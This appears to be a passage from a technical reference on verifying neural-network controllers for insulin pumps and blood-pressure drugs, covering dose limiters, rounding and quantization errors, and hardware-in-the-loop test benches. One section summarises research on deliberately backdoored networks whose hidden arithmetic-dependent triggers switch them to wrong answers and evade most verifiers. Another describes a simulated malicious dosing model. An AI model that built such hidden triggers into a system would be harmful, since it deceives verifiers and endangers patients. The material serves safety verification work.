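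Two gaps remain between these proofs and the app. The phone runs the Swift code, and no tool checks that the Dafny translation matches it. The researchers kept the two versions alike line by line and ran the same unit tests on both, which makes a mismatch less likely. The app's core also has about 5,100 lines, and an error anywhere in them could affect dosing.

The researchers also assume that the sensor, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system work and that nobody has tampered with them. They do not trust the pump driver, the 14,500 lines of software that translate the app's commands for the pump, so a small checker compares each message from the driver with the command the app issued. To test the checker, they attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands. The checker caught every manipulation.

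### Detecting a change in the patient

The simple controller can also be wrong, because it relies on a setting for how far a unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. During a run, the same unit might lower it twice as far. Every five minutes, the app therefore compares the change in glucose over the past half hour with the change the insulin should have caused. If glucose has fallen by over 30 mg/dL more than expected, the app stops the insulin. It resumes the insulin if the mismatch disappears within two hours, and otherwise alerts the user and hands over control.

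The condition concerns true glucose, but the app has only sensor readings and pump records. The researchers represented the true values in Dafny with variables that exist only in the proof, and assumed that sensor readings are within 10% of the true values and pump records within 1%. Under those assumptions, they proved that if the readings pass the app's check, the true values satisfy the condition.

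The 10% assumption is optimistic, because current glucose sensors have an average error of roughly 8 to 10%, so single readings often miss by more. It also makes the check very cautious. If two readings half an hour apart are both 160 mg/dL, 10% errors in opposite directions could mean that glucose actually fell from 176 to 144. Because of that possible 32 mg/dL fall, the check would stop insulin for someone whose readings are steady and whose insulin dose is right.

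The printed formula for the expected change also wrongly gives the background requirement and the delivered insulin the same sign, although they push glucose in opposite directions. An app that used the formula as printed would stop insulin almost constantly. The real check fired far less often, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the app. Anyone who reuses the formula should derive it again.

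### Simulated attacks and one real user

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limiter on 21 virtual patients, multiplying the network's doses by ten to imitate a malicious model. Without the limiter, the patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would have killed real people. With it, they spent 78% of their time in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, compared with 88% for the unaltered network. A reviewer would most want to know how much of the remaining 22% was below the range, because low glucose is the device's main hazard, but the researchers do not report it.

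The tests covered only extreme attacks. A subtler model could stay within its dose allowance and use it when the person is most vulnerable, such as just before exercise. The check for changes in the patient could not be tested because the simulator does not support them.

The limiter could also have spoiled a good network, so they ran the unaltered one with it. These are the average shares of time in range:

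| Controller | Virtual children | Virtual adolescents | Virtual adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 77.31% | 81.98% | 88.25% |
| Network alone | 86.60% | 85.23% | 93.49% |
| Network with limiter | 85.42% | 82.38% | 92.88% |

Adults and children kept most of the network's benefit, but adolescents lost nearly all of it and did about as well as they would have with the simple controller alone.

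Seven people have used GlucOS, but only one let it deliver insulin. The other six, all students, used only its low-glucose alerts for two months, and their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. That result is encouraging for the alerts, though there was no control group, and it provides no evidence about the limiter.

Bob began using the app with the simple controller in November 2023 and switched to the network at the end of January 2024. In the reported week, his time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3%, and he had no readings below 70. One week of data from one person who already had excellent control cannot show that the network is better. The data on how often the limiter acted are more useful. The two models issued the same command 33.0% of the time, the pump followed the network 39.9% of the time, and it followed the simple controller the other 27.1%. Limiting was routine, so developers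 should evaluate the network and the limiter as one controller.

By July 2025, Bob had replaced the network with a rule-based model similar to the one in OpenAPS. The proofs about the limiter still held because they did not depend on the network. A proof about the network's weights would not have applied to the new model.

The university's ethics board approved the study of the six students but exempted Bob's use from review as "self evaluation", although his was the only case in which the software could have caused an overdose. A co-author who specializes in type 1 diabetes wrote rules for stopping, such as 8% of a week with glucose below 70 mg/dL, or a day with fewer than 200 successful dosing cycles out of 288. The researchers met Bob weekly to check his data, and he saw his own specialist every three months instead of once a year.

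### What a limiter costs the patient

A limiter restricts correct early predictions as well as wrong ones. Suppose the person in the example is about to eat a meal that requires 8 units of insulin, and the network correctly predicts this. The limiter lets the network give 3 units in advance. The other 5 must wait until glucose rises and the simple controller responds, which is late because insulin acts slowly. A larger allowance would help at this meal but would also permit a larger overdose when the network is wrong.

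Stopping insulin is also risky, because a person with no insulin can become dangerously ill. Over 90 days, the check for changes in Bob's body stopped his insulin 9% of the time, or about two hours a day. The longest interruption lasted 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week and traced all five of its longer interruptions to exercise, when stopping was probably right. They did not classify the other interruptions.

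In the short term, too little insulin is safer than too much, because a shortage usually takes longer to do harm. Neither error is safer with vasopressors, so a limiter for them would have to raise the network's dose to a minimum as well as cap it at a maximum.

Sensor errors are a more basic weakness. If the sensor reads 200 mg/dL when the true value is 100, the simple controller and the network both respond to 200. Their proposed doses may agree closely, in which case the limiter does not act and the person receives insulin that could cause a severe low. The check for changes in the body may not help, because a sensor that reads steadily too high shows no unexpected fall. The low-glucose alerts use the same readings, so the app's layers of protection can all fail together, and only an independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, would reveal the error.

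### Limiting a controller with a learned forecast

A different design predicts the result of each dose before giving it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, applied it to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. This program's reward depends on the patient's glucose. Learning by mistake is unacceptable on a real patient, and the controller's range of actions makes the danger plain. It turns the network's output a, between −1 and 1, into a pump rate:

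rate = 5 × e^(4 × (a − 1)) units per minute

At a = 1, the pump would deliver 25 units in five minutes, which could easily be fatal. At a = −1, it would still deliver about 0.1 units per hour, so the network cannot completely stop the insulin by itself.

A second network, trained on the patient's glucose and insulin records, forecasts how glucose would respond to each candidate series of doses. The limiter rejects any series forecast to take glucose below 54 mg/dL and picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest. If it rejects them all, a backup safety controller chooses the dose. Huang and colleagues tested the system in simulation, not on real patients. The simulated adults spent 72.51% of their time in range, an increase of 2.54% over the baseline controller, without more severe highs or lows.

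In principle, this limiter is better than the one in GlucOS at allowing early doses, because it limits doses by their expected effect rather than their distance from a cautious baseline. But its safety depends on the forecast. Networks trained on patients' records can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose, as did the glucose predictors that Kushner and colleagues checked. When glucose is low, a network with that error would forecast safer glucose levels after a larger dose, so the limiter would reject a small dose and approve a large one.

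Developers who use such a limiter therefore still have to verify a network, though this may be easier. They would have to prove that more insulin never raises the forecast, and test how much the forecast can overestimate glucose when it is low. The threshold also needs a clinical justification, because a limit of 54 mg/dL permits forecasts between 54 and 70, which are already too low.

### Copying a controller that people have used

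The University of Virginia's network was trained to copy the university's own insulin algorithm, which people had already used, so it relies on that algorithm's record instead of a dose limiter. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that in the hotel trial of the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, the 15 adults spent 1.88% of their time below 70 mg/dL on the network and 1.79% on the original. Their average glucose was 130 mg/dL on the network and 132 mg/dL on the original.

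The trial also ran both algorithms at the same time on the same inputs. Their proposed rates differed by 0.031 units per hour on average, or about 0.0026 units per five-minute dose. If every difference went in the same direction, the total would be about 0.7 units a day, which is small for most adults. This comparison is more informative about the copy than the glucose results are, because a person's glucose varies from day to day for many reasons other than the algorithm.

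The miniature successor that Pryor and colleagues tested needs 11 kB of storage, compared with about 3,500 kB for the previous version. Six adults used it at home for a week and their usual commercial systems for another week. Their average glucose was 161 mg/dL with the miniature network and 168 with their usual care, and they spent 1.6% of the time below 70. When they did not announce meals, they were in range 67.7% of the time. The study tested safety and feasibility, made no statistical comparison, and did not compare the network with the original algorithm in use. The evidence that the two are equivalent therefore comes from the retrospective analysis of small automatic doses, with its 99% bound of 0.0317 units.

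### Which evidence carries over to the copy

If the copy's dose is always within ε of the original's, and the original never exceeds a ceiling L, then the copy never exceeds L + ε. The average and 99% figures for the Virginia networks are not enough to establish such an ε, because they do not limit the maximum difference.

Small differences can also add up. Insulin stays active for up to six hours, a period that covers 72 doses. If each dose were 0.0317 units too high, the person would have up to 2.3 extra units active, enough to matter. This calculation is pessimistic because most differences were smaller and the algorithm gives less insulin when it counts more as active. Still, developers need to know whether the errors cancel out or tend in one direction, particularly at low glucose.

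The original's safety record applies to the copy only in situations where researchers have observed the original in people and shown that the copy agrees with it.

| Situation | Evidence about the original | Evidence that the copy agrees | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days like those in the trials | Use by people | Comparison on the same inputs | Most of the safety record |
| States that only the simulator produced | Simulation | Comparison during training and testing | The simulated record |
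| Events in trials that the simulator cannot produce | Use by people | None until developers compare them | Nothing yet |
| Events in neither | None | None | Nothing |

The third row is the easiest to fix. Developers can feed the copy the stored inputs from every earlier trial of the original, including days with illness, hard exercise or a failing sensor, and look at the largest differences between the two instead of the average. This replay needs no new patients, but it tests each decision separately, so it would not show how the patient's glucose would have changed if the copy had been in control.

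Evidence about the rest of the device, such as the pump's mechanics and alarms, still applies if the developers leave those parts unchanged. The network must also give the same outputs on the pump's chip as it did in the comparison, but rounding can change them. The copy is no safer than the original in situations where the two agree.

The miniature network matched the original exactly below 70 mg/dL, but this result may rest on few readings. If the analysis used only the week of the trial, six people produced about 12,000 readings, of which roughly 190 (1.6%) were below 70. Even if those readings were independent, the rule of 3 would allow a mismatch in up to about 1.6% of such cases. A verifier could instead try to prove that the network proposes a dose of zero at every reading below 70, for all permitted values of the other inputs. If each weight takes four bytes, the network's 11 kB can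 hold about 2,800 weights, compared with 13,000 in the aircraft networks that three verifiers handled completely in 2026.

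## Checking that the device computes what was proved

A proof normally applies to the *reference network*, which is the trained network calculated exactly, but the device runs a converted copy. A proof that the reference network never proposes more than 1.40 units therefore applies to the pump only if developers also establish how much the copy's doses can differ from the reference network's.

### Where the copy departs from the reference

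Chips usually store fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding the first sum loses the 1. If the chip subtracts first, the answer is 1. The numbers in an insulin network are normally far smaller, so rounding should change its doses by about a millionth of a unit, far less than the smallest dose any pump can deliver.

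Even an error that small can break a property that only just holds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows this for SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. In the same way, a device could forecast slightly higher glucose for more insulin despite a proof that it never would. The difference would have no clinical effect, so developers should state such properties with a small tolerance.

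*Quantization* causes much larger errors. It replaces the network's numbers with small integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the usual formulas:

integer = clamp(round(value / s) + z)

recovered value = s × (integer − z)

The scale s is the size of one step, z is an offset (often 0), and "clamp" forces the result into the available range, such as −128 to 127. The invented unit from the start of this reference computes max(0, 0.01 × glucose − 0.5 × active insulin − 0.6). If both weights share the scale 0.5/127 (about 0.0039), the weight −0.5 becomes exactly −127. The weight 0.01 is 2.54 steps, which rounds to 3, so the device uses 0.0118. At 180 mg/dL with 2 units of insulin active, the device then outputs 0.53 units instead of 0.20. Developers can avoid this error by rescaling the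 inputs so that the weights have similar sizes, or by using 16-bit integers.

Clamping can do more harm than rounding. Developers usually choose the scale of a layer's inputs from sample data. If active insulin never exceeded 5.1 units in the sample, the device may store 8 units as 5.1. At 400 mg/dL, the exact network's unit then outputs 0, because 4 − 4 − 0.6 is negative, but the device's copy outputs 0.85. Above 5.1 units, the error in the stored value grows with the amount of insulin already in the patient.

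Compilers and libraries also introduce differences. According to *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026), a typical compiler restructures a model's calculations before generating code for the chip, which can change the order of additions. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured the combined effect by running one 8-bit image classifier, with its scales fixed, on several processors. Two processors gave identical answers on all 1,000 images if they ran the same integer routine, but matched on only 958 to 965 if the routines differed, although accuracy barely changed. The 32-bit floating-point version matched on all 1,000 for every pair measured. The integer routines add up the products exactly but rescale and round the totals differently. In a dosing network, a disagreement at the last rounding would shift the dose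 by one step of the output scale, perhaps 0.01 units, while one in an early layer could grow in later layers.

Shin also found that software for a Qualcomm chip discarded the scales in the supplied file, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The model still compiled and ran without an error message. Another vendor's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer.

The device also has to prepare inputs exactly as the reference does. With the glucose rescaling mismatch described earlier, a reading of 40 mg/dL reaches the network as 76, so the pump could deliver insulin when the patient's glucose is severely low. In Shin's tests, the choice of how to resize and crop images changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantization did.

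A correct dose can also arrive late. If the pump keeps its last rate of 4 units per hour for 30 minutes when the new rate should have been zero, the patient receives 2 extra units. In one of Shin's tests, a missing library file caused the program to switch silently from the graphics processor to the CPU, and each answer took 11.83 milliseconds instead of 0.41. That delay wouldn't affect a pump with five minutes to spare, but it might affect a device that reacts within milliseconds.

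Finally, memory faults can change the weights. In 8-bit storage, one flipped bit turns the weight −127 into +1, so the unit above would almost ignore active insulin. At 180 mg/dL with 2 units active, the quantized unit's output would rise from 0.53 to 1.53. Programming errors can have similar effects. A bug in Shin's handling of an output buffer cut accuracy to 0.14% without raising an error. Devices can guard against flipped bits by computing a checksum of the stored weights before each dose and stopping if it has changed.

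### Verified networks that broke their guarantee

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors alone can invalidate a proof. They trained image classifiers to resist small pixel changes and picked 64 images for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that no permitted change altered the classifier's answer. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, and used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the answer. Then they randomly changed that image's pixels by up to 0.0000002 at a time.

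Jia and Rinard searched for images inside the proven region that the running software classified differently. They tested five implementations of each network, which differed only in the routine for one type of layer, and found such an image in 82 of 320 attempts. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. They warn that verifying a slightly wider region than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone also bounds the rounding error, which can be much larger in some networks.

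These inputs were contrived. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much the problem matters for ordinary ones. The certificates came from a formally verified program that computed without rounding. Murray could break them on three image classifiers, but only with specially constructed images and pixel changes far too small to be of interest. The search found no failures for ordinary test images with changes of the usual size.

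Murray then added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect in the output. In exact arithmetic the two cancel almost perfectly. The certificates did not change, and accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Yet 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a permitted alteration that changed the answer, because rounding errors on numbers around a million exceeded the small differences that decide it.

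Szász and colleagues went further and deliberately built networks whose answers depend on how the arithmetic is done. They added a unit that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, or its 64-bit equivalent, and used the result to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. One such network scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed this trigger. Another network's trigger depended on the order of additions. With one software library on a graphics processor, it scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. Six of the ten set-ups missed that trigger.

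Training is very unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident, so these results matter most to developers who accept networks from outside sources. They also show why calling a network "verified" means little without describing the device it runs on. A small pump chip is easier to describe than a graphics processor because it can perform the same additions in the same order every time. Szász and colleagues point out that when the order is fixed, bounds remain valid if the verifier uses the device's order, precision and rounding.

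### Proofs about the copy itself

Developers can try to prove a limit on the gap between the two networks' outputs. Debbas and colleagues did this for ten of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, converted to 6, 8 and 10 bits. When each input could vary by ±0.012, the tightest method confined the gap to a range that averaged 1.4 wide on the networks' own output scale. When inputs could vary by ±0.10, the best range was 435 wide.

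Much of this looseness comes from the analysis. The researchers' method bounds each network separately and subtracts the results, so it ignores that both receive the same input. If the dose runs from 0 to 1 unit over some region, that calculation allows a gap of up to 1 unit even for a perfect copy. At the second-widest setting, going from 6 to 10 bits changed these bounds by less than 0.3%, so they hardly measured the effect of quantization. An older method, which tracks the difference between the networks directly, did better on wide regions.

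Splitting the domain helps but takes more computing time. Covering the widest region with pieces of the smallest size means dividing each input's range into nine, which gives about 59,000 pieces for five inputs. At roughly 0.1 seconds per piece, this takes about an hour and a half. The same splitting for the eight inputs of the Virginia insulin network would produce 43 million pieces and take about 47 days.

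It may be better to prove the dose ceiling directly for the integer network. Jia and Rinard recommended quantized networks because integer arithmetic allows a proof to account for all rounding. Exact methods exist, though Debbas and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and hard to scale. The proof must also use the rounding rule of the routine that will run on the device, because the processors in Shin's study differed in how they rounded.

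Verifying the program code would cover still more of the chain. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, this approach suits short pieces of code, such as the function that rescales the inputs, and it still depends on the compiler translating the C code correctly.

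### Running the two side by side

Whatever they manage to prove, developers should run the reference and the device on the same recorded inputs:

1. Save the network file, compiler, libraries and settings, so that anyone can rebuild the same program.
2. Collect raw readings from trials and simulated patients, before any rescaling. Add the edges of the input domain and the inputs where the reference's dose comes closest to the ceiling.
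3. Run the reference on them in 64-bit arithmetic and save the output of every layer.
4. Compile the device's code for an ordinary computer and run the same inputs. Differences here usually come from quantization or input preparation.
5. Load the final program onto the target chip and repeat. New differences come from the chip's compiler, its libraries or its memory.
6. Record the largest difference and its direction, and trace any surprise to the first layer where the outputs disagree.
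7. Time every decision on the chip while the radio, display and alarms are also working.

Any change to the network, the compiler or a library means repeating steps 4 to 7.

The desktop run is convenient but cannot replace the run on the chip. In a layer of 16 units, the 16 products of 8-bit numbers add up to at most about 520,000, and a 32-bit total can hold two billion, so the sum is exact. However, *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that some desktop processors first add pairs of products in 16 bits. A 16-bit total stops at 32,767, but two large products can add up to 64,770. The desktop could then give a wrong dose where the pump gives the right one, or hide an error that both should have shown.

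For an integer network, the best target is an exact match. If developers fully specify the integer arithmetic and run it as a second reference, any difference in the chip's output indicates a fault, and they don't have to decide how much error is acceptable.

### A margin of 0.10 units

Suppose the proof shows that the reference never gives a dose above 1.40 units, and the clinical limit is 1.50 units. The device's dose may then exceed the reference's by up to 0.10 units. Developers run 100,000 inputs through the device and the reference, about 347 days of decisions for one wearer, and find a largest difference of 0.03 units.

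This result comes from a sample of inputs. If those inputs were independent draws from real use, then by the rule of 3, differences above 0.03 could still occur in up to 0.003% of decisions, or about one every four months for each wearer. The rule does not limit the size of those differences, so one could exceed 0.10.

To prove a limit, developers can carry the error through the network layer by layer. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Suppose the values entering a layer are off by at most e, the sizes of the weights into any unit add up to at most W, and the layer's own rounding, including its rounded weights, adds at most r. Every output of the layer is then off by at most:

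W × e + r

With W = 2, r = 0.002 and an input error of 0.002, the bound grows like this, as long as no value needs clamping:

| After layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error (units) | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.126 |

If the network has four layers, the proof shows that the device can never propose more than 1.462 units for any input in the domain. With five layers the proof fails, even if the largest difference ever observed is 0.03. With 24 layers, as in the Virginia network, the same arithmetic gives an error bound of about 67,000 units, which would be useless because the real error would be far smaller.

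Murray's method for floating-point networks also adds up rounding error layer by layer, using a theorem checked in Rocq. Including rounding lowered the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% on one set, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on a harder set. Murray raised the second figure to 27.52% by running the network in higher precision and using the measurements in the bound. Measurements can support the proof because the theorem extends what was measured at one input to all its neighbours.

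A requirement for a dose of exactly zero, such as no insulin below 70 mg/dL, leaves no margin. The device can still meet it by delivering nothing whenever the copy's dose is no larger than the proven error, here 0.062 units. For a plain ceiling of 1.50, a dose limiter after the network is simpler than these calculations, but it does not correct wrong doses below the ceiling.

### An insulin controller on a small chip

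Chakrabarty, Healey and colleagues (2020), in *Embedded Model Predictive Control for a Wearable Artificial Pancreas*, compared a desktop insulin controller with a version for very limited hardware. Like the original Virginia algorithm, their controller searches for the best doses using a model of the patient, and it is not a neural network. They simplified the calculation, chose a faster search method, and ran the controller on a Feather M0, a small hobbyist board with 32 kB of working memory and no floating-point hardware. The patients were simulated.

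The two versions kept the median virtual patient in the healthy glucose range for 84.3% and 83.1% of the time when the controller received meal information in advance, and for 66.2% and 66.0% when it did not. Equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.0013 and 0.0028. These tests assume that the versions differ by more than a chosen margin, so a small p-value is evidence that the difference is within that margin.

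This is good evidence that a cheap chip can run a demanding controller. A comparison of doses would be stronger evidence that the copy matches the original, because time in range averages over thousands of decisions and one dangerous dose would hardly change it. Goez-Mora, Villa-Tamayo and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the hardware in *Performance Analysis of Different Embedded Systems and Open-Source Optimization Packages*. They ran four insulin controllers, also not neural networks, on six small computers, and measured the deviation from a reference in the engineering software MATLAB as well as execution time, processor temperature and energy use.

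Running time is harder to bound for these controllers than for a ReLU network, which does much the same arithmetic whatever the input. The battery controller in *Composing Optimized Embedded Software Architectures for Physics-Based EKF-MPC Smart Sensor* took longest when its quick first solution broke a limit and it had to run a full search. An insulin controller of this type could be slowest when a patient's glucose is near a safety limit, in which case a timing test on ordinary days would miss its worst case.

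## Testing the real device on a simulated patient

Replaying recorded inputs through a pump's chip tests only the dose calculation, not the sensor, the pump's mechanics or the patient's response. A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test includes all three, with a simulated patient in place of a person. Much of the published work concerns controllers for people who are losing blood. These controllers give fluid or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to return the *mean arterial pressure* (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) to a target. Guidelines for shock generally recommend at least 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A test bench for insulin pumps would also need a sensor, a pump and a simulated patient.

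### The parts of a bench

In 2024, Tivay, Bighamian and colleagues, in *A Generative Approach to Testing the Performance of Physiological Control Algorithms*, described a bench whose patient is a set of equations fitted to data from sheep. Some of the researchers worked at the FDA. Their controller treats blood loss with fluid, and the bench repeats these steps in real time:

1. The control algorithm requests an infusion rate.
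2. A real infusion pump receives the request and pumps fluid.
3. The bench measures how much fluid the pump actually delivered.
4. The patient model computes what that amount does to the blood pressure.
5. A pressure generator reproduces the pressure wave physically, and a transducer, the kind of sensor that hospitals connect to an artery, measures it.
6. A patient monitor processes the signal and returns a reading to the algorithm.

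Mirinejad, Parvinian and colleagues (2019) connected real devices to a simulated patient in *Evaluation of Fluid Resuscitation Control Algorithms via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Test Bed*, and the 2024 bench extends their design.

The log should record the simulated patient's true pressure, the monitor's reading, the rate the algorithm requests and the rate the pump delivers, all on one clock. If the true pressure is 45 mmHg and the monitor reads 60, the fault is in the sensing. If the algorithm requests 100 mL per minute and the pump delivers 60, the fault is in the pump or the link to it. A bench test can locate faults that a trial cannot, because a real patient's true pressure is known only through the sensor.

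In *An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, Snider, Berard and colleagues (2022) describe a US Army test bench that uses water in place of most of the equations. A pump circulates the water through a loop of tubing while a transducer and a hospital monitor read the pressure. The height of the water in a raised reservoir sets the average pressure, and the reservoir's shape determines how pressure responds to added fluid. In pigs, pressure rose linearly with the volume of whole blood infused, so the reservoir for blood is a cylinder with an equivalent radius of 27 mm. About 31 mL of water raises its level by 13.6 mm and the pressure by 1 mmHg. Salt solution had less and less effect as the volume grew, so its reservoir widens toward the top like a funnel.

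Another pump draws water out to imitate bleeding. The bleeding rate is the pressure multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a clot forms. If the pressure rises above 70 mmHg, the software raises the factor to imitate the clot breaking loose.

To imitate a vasopressor, Berard, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*, added a motorised needle valve. The drug narrows the arteries, and the valve narrows the tube. They fitted a curve to the pressure rises that different infusion rates of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, had produced in pigs. They then measured the pressure at each of 1,700 motor positions. To make the pressure climb at a realistic speed, the software sets the motor's speed with this formula:

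steps per minute = (mmHg per minute wanted) / (mmHg per step at this position)

The benches differ in how much of the device is real:

| Bench | Patient | Sensing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tivay and colleagues | Equations | Real transducer and monitor | Real pump, with its output measured |
| Snider and colleagues, fluid | Water reservoir and scripted bleeding | Real transducer and monitor | Real pump moving water |
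| Berard and colleagues, vasopressor | The same, plus the valve | Real transducer | No drug pump, because the requested rate goes straight to the valve |

The controller on the vasopressor bench is a script on a desktop computer, so a test there includes neither a drug pump nor the device's own chip. That is reasonable for choosing among designs, but evidence about a product requires running the compiled network on the device's own chip and having it drive the device's own pump.

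### What a running loop exposes

Snider and colleagues tested a simple controller that looks up the infusion rate in a table according to how far the pressure is from its target. When the controller received a reading every 120 seconds, the pressure overshot and triggered the bench's rule for a broken clot, so the simulated bleeding worsened again. This did not happen with a reading every 5 seconds. At 500 mL per minute, a pump delivers a litre of fluid in 120 seconds and 42 mL in 5 seconds. Both versions used the same table, so a proof about the table alone would have applied equally to both.

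Tubing also adds delay. If the line to the patient holds 1 mL of drug-free fluid when treatment starts, the drug takes nearly eight minutes to arrive at 0.13 mL per minute, the lowest norepinephrine rate in the Army's pig experiments. At 2 mL per minute it takes 30 seconds. A controller that gets no response to a low rate will probably raise it, and the drug then arrives at a much higher rate than the patient needed.

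Some of Tivay and colleagues' virtual patients needed so much fluid that the pump ran at its maximum rate. This is a known hazard for a *PID controller*, which sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. If the pump cannot go any faster, the accumulated error keeps growing and can keep the dose high long after the pressure has recovered. Their controller, which uses only the first two terms, avoids this by reducing the accumulated error whenever the requested rate exceeds what the pump can deliver.

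Berard and colleagues also added noise by pinching the tubing at random to move the pressure by about 7 mmHg either way, an amount based on the variation in three pigs. The average overshoot of their test controllers rose from 0.63% of the target to 3.97%. The disturbance itself caused some of that increase, because overshoot is measured at the highest pressure in the run and the disturbance raises the pressure by itself. Logging both the disturbance and the pump's rate would separate this effect from the controllers' contribution.

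Equipment also breaks in ways that no simulation includes. Chalumuri, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Assessment of In Vivo and In Silico Evaluation*, tested a fluid controller on 13 pigs and excluded two because of hardware problems. Excluding them was sensible for comparing a mathematical model with animals, but those two runs may be the most useful of the 13 for a safety argument.

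### The order of work

The steps before the first run matter as much as the runs:

1. Check the patient model against data that played no part in building it.
2. Choose scenarios from the hazard analysis, including the patients who are hardest to treat.
3. Agree on pass criteria with clinicians, and freeze them together with the software version.
4. Run each scenario without faults, several times.
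5. Inject faults, first one at a time and then in combinations that could plausibly occur together.
6. Report every run, including the ones that someone stopped, and start again after any change to the software.

Engineers can create most equipment faults cheaply:

| Fault | How to produce it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked line | Clamp the tube while the pump runs | Time until the alarm, and the surge when the clamp opens |
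| Air in the line | Inject a bubble of known size | Whether the pump detects it, and how much drug the patient misses |
| Lost messages | Disconnect the controller from the pump for ten seconds, then for ten minutes | The pump's rate during the gap, and the first dose after it |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last reading | How far the dose moves before an alarm |
| Misplaced sensor | Mount the transducer 10 cm too low, which adds about 7 mmHg | The patient's true pressure once the controller has settled |
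| Patient beyond the pump's limit | Simulate heavy bleeding | The alarm, and any overshoot when the bleeding stops |

Small faults in an insulin pump can have large effects. Standard insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so a bubble of 10 microlitres, about a fifth of a drop, displaces one unit. A person with a background rate of 1 unit per hour would miss an hour of insulin.

The engineers also have to decide in advance what the pump should do when messages are lost. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) gives norepinephrine's half-life as about 2.4 minutes. If the pump stops when the link fails, only about a quarter of the drug remains after five minutes, and the pressure may collapse. If the pump keeps its last rate, a patient who is recovering may get far too much. A clinician has to choose between these options, and the engineers can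 then measure on the bench how long the simulated patient stays safe under that choice. The stuffed-animal test of the GlucOS insulin app was fault injection of this kind.

### How a patient model earns trust

The strongest test of a patient model is whether it predicts the responses of animals or people whose data its builders did not use. In *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, Chalumuri, Arabidarrehdor and colleagues (2024) built a model with 25 parameters, grouped into blood volume, heart rate, the volume pumped per beat, and blood pressure. They fitted it to 27 experiments on 22 sheep.

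To create a virtual patient, they picked a sheep at random for each group of parameters and copied the whole group. This preserves the relationships within each group, whereas choosing every parameter separately had produced many impossible patients in their earlier work. With 27 experiments and four groups, there are 27^4, or 531,441, combinations. They created 19,683 more by averaging the parameters of three sheep at a time, then drew samples of 10,000 and 50,000 from the whole collection.

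They then tried to reproduce each experiment using virtual patients built only from the other 26. Five sheep contributed two experiments each, so for ten of the 27 experiments, the other 26 may still have included one from the same animal, which would make the test a little easier.

A second dataset, from 12 pigs, is more convincing. Unlike the sheep, the pigs were under anaesthesia, and they bled and received fluid on a different schedule. The researchers called a virtual patient relevant to a pig if its error was at most 25% on every measured variable. On average, the range spanned by the relevant virtual patients contained over 96% of a pig's data points. The best match for each pig had an average error below 12%.

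These figures show that the collection contains a close match for almost every pig, but not that anyone could have predicted how a given pig would respond. The researchers picked the matches after seeing each pig's data, and set each virtual patient's starting values close to the pig's own. For testing a device, coverage may be more useful than prediction, since the aim is to expose the controller to the full variety of patients.

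One of the 12 pigs had no match, even among 50,000 virtual patients. Its blood pressure stayed at about 30 mmHg for the last two hours, which the researchers attribute mainly to anaesthesia. A resuscitation device has to cope with pressure that stays that low, so a test using only these virtual patients would have left out the pig in the most danger.

The model can also be tested on how well it predicts the controller's performance, and not just the animal's physiology. In the experiment with 13 pigs, Chalumuri and colleagues ran the same controller, at a slow and a fast setting, on pigs and on virtual subjects. They report that the model predicted how quickly the pressure rose and settled, how far it overshot, and the difference between the two settings. A developer could use a model like this to choose between settings with some confidence, at least for anaesthetised pigs.

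#### Nine patients instead of ten thousand

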